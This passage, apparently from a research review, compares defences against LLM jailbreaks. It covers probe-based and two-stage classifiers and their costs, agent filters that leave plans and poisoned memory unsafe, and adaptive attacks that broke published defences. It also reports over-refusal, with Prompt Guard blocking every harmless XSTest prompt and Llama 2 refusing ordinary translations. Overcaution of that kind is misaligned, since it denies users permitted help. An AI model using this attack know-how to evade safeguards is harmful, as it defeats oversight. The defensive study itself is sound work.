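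This was more expensive, so they added a cheap first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges on to the better classifier:

cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

Let the second stage cost 1. A first stage that costs a third as much and passes on 10% of exchanges gives a total of about 0.43. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model has already computed:

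p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h stands for the activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability. The calculation is much like measuring the refusal signal along a direction, and it takes almost no compute. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so total compute falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what the earlier two-stage version used.

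A probe may also be harder to fool with a cipher, because it uses the activations of the guarded model, which has to read the cipher to answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate classifier tended to make different mistakes, and combining them caught more attacks than either did alone.

The table compares the versions. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Costs are percentages of the earlier classifiers' cost, not of the cost of running the guarded model.

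| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Real requests refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier prompt and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The newer classifiers clearly cost less to run than the earlier ones. They are probably also more secure, though this is less certain for any single version. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer versions together had 8, where the earlier rate would give about 19, which is stronger evidence. The comparison is still rough, because the forbidden questions, the rewards and the guarded models changed between tests.

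Cunningham and colleagues contrast the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. But in their own measurements, the earlier design refused only 0.073% of real requests, so the improvement is much smaller than that comparison suggests. When they tested the probe by itself, it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist may get far more refusals than the average user.

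These classifiers cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They do not protect against requests about fraud or hacking unless the company writes new rules and retrains the classifiers.

### Agents can do harm before the final answer

Screening the final reply protects a chatbot's users better than it protects the environment an agent acts in. Mia and colleagues tested a defence in which a model evaluates the reply before releasing it. Against an attack that splits a harmful goal into steps, the defence cut harmful final replies from 11.5% to zero, but the agent's plans were still unsafe 94% of the time. When an attack planted harmful instructions in the agent's memory, no final replies were harmful, but the memory was unsafe in 96% of cases.

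A chatbot's discarded plan has no effect, but an agent may already have sent an email or changed a file by the time a filter blocks its final message. The defence also increased the time per task from 122 seconds to about 500 under the attack that splits up goals.

### Attackers who know the defence

A test with old attacks shows only that those attacks now fail. Real attackers choose their method after the defence is in place, so the average success rate over a list of attacks matters less to them than the highest:

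worst-case rate = max(rate of attack 1, rate of attack 2, …)

In tests by Mia and colleagues, attacks succeeded 20% of the time on average when the prompt included safe examples, but one automated search method still succeeded 66% of the time. That figure probably understates the risk, because the attack had not been adjusted to get around the examples.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the general case for testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with a particular defence in mind. It adapted attacks to a range of published defences that had looked strong in their original tests, and broke most of them. This fits an old lesson in computer security that a defence that depends on attackers not knowing about it will stop working once they find out.

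The defences described here have faced very different amounts of pressure from attackers who could adapt. Xu and colleagues used the same puzzles with and without a defence. Ackerman and Panickssery deleted the old markers and then gave the attacker new labels. Only Anthropic's classifiers faced large numbers of people who could spend weeks studying the system's refusals and trying again.

The results depend on who is testing the defence. No participant in the company's reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme found one using automated tools and a lot of effort. An attack collected later got past the deployed classifiers nearly every time. A failed search is evidence that a jailbreak takes effort to find, but it can't prove that none exists.

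### Looking safe by refusing everything

A defence can get a perfect safety score by refusing every request, and Prompt Guard, one of the classifiers that Mia and colleagues tested, came close to doing so. It stopped all nine attacks completely, which would have ranked it first on attack success rate alone, but it also blocked all 250 harmless prompts in XSTest. It judged the set's 200 harmful prompts correctly, so its overall accuracy was 44% (200 of 450), compared with 94% for the undefended Llama model. XSTest is a hard test because its harmless prompts often sound dangerous, and Prompt Guard might do better on everyday requests or with a different setting.

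The Llama 2 models resisted several of the attacks by Xu and colleagues better than most other models, but they also refused far more harmless requests, so their resistance may not be a sign of good safety training. In the test that asked for French translations, the researchers inserted a short phrase from a harmful request at the beginning, middle or end of 520 ordinary questions. Even without the inserted phrase, the Llama 2 models refused these questions more often than the other models did.

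The keyword rule may have overcounted refusals. It treats the word "illegal" as a sign of refusal, so a faithful translation containing the word would count as a refusal. That problem affected every model, though, so it can't easily explain why Llama 2 stood out.

This affects how to interpret some of the overload results, because a model that refuses whenever it sees an alarming word may resist an overload attack without having more capacity or understanding the request better. It may lose that protection once the attacker replaces the word. On Llama 2 7B, milder wording did work better than the puzzles.

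Over-refusal rates measured on different sets of requests are not directly comparable. The same system could refuse 8% of the safe prompts in XSTest and 0.05% of real requests, because XSTest's safe prompts are written to resemble harmful ones and most real requests do not resemble them. The rate on real traffic also includes some correct refusals, since some users are attackers.

### How the defences compare

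The table lists the main results. The rates come from different models, requests and judges, so they show how much each defence changed the rate from its own baseline, but not how the defences compare with each other.

| Defence | Tested against overload? | Effect on attacks | Effect on harmless requests | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two refusals in the prompt | Yes, puzzles | ChatGPT: 88.3% to 42.6% | Not measured | Longer prompt |
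| Warning instruction | Yes, puzzles | ChatGPT: 88.3% to 61.7%; Vicuna 7B: 50.2% to 74.1% | Not measured | Slightly longer prompt |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes, extra tasks | Missed every prompt; passed up to 45% of harmful replies | Not measured | A second model |
| One refusal after the request | No, many-shot and multi-turn | 76.7% to 2.8% | Refusals: 9.0% to 9.2% | 0.05 seconds |
| Request placed last | No, long harmless text | Fewer harmful answers | Not measured | Needs a separate request box |
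| Fine-tuning on many-shot attacks | No, many-shot | Inappropriate replies: 44% to 2% on one set | Fewer refusals | Weaker style in long chats |
| Fine-tuning on multi-turn attacks | No, many-shot and multi-turn | 76.7% to 30.3% | Refusals: 9% to 28% | About 4 hours of training |
| Analysing the user's intention | No, nine other attacks | 34% to 4.2% | Refusals: 8% to 32.4% | Slower replies |
| Perplexity filter | No, many-shot and multi-turn | 76.7% to 68.3% | Not measured | 0.9 seconds |
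| Randomised copies | No, nine other attacks | 34% to 20% | Refusals: 8% to 10% | Over four times slower |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Not specifically | Jailbreaks refused: 14% to over 95% | 0.38 points more refusals | 23.7% more computing |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, 2026 | Not specifically | 1 high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of real requests refused | 3.5% of the earlier classifiers' cost |

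Only three of these defences were tested on prompts that their designers describe as overloading. The models attacked in those tests date from 2023 and 2024. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme could use extra tasks in their attacks, but the published results don't separate these attacks from others.

None of these three defences reduces the load on the model. If overload causes the failures, the most direct defence would be a second model that deletes the extra tasks and passes on only the question, still disguised. Another defence would decode the question and leave all the tasks in place. Testing both on the same attack would show developers which one to build and would also test whether overload is the cause. Only deleting the tasks should restore refusals if the model has run out of capacity, and only decoding the question should do so if the model has failed to recognise the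 request.
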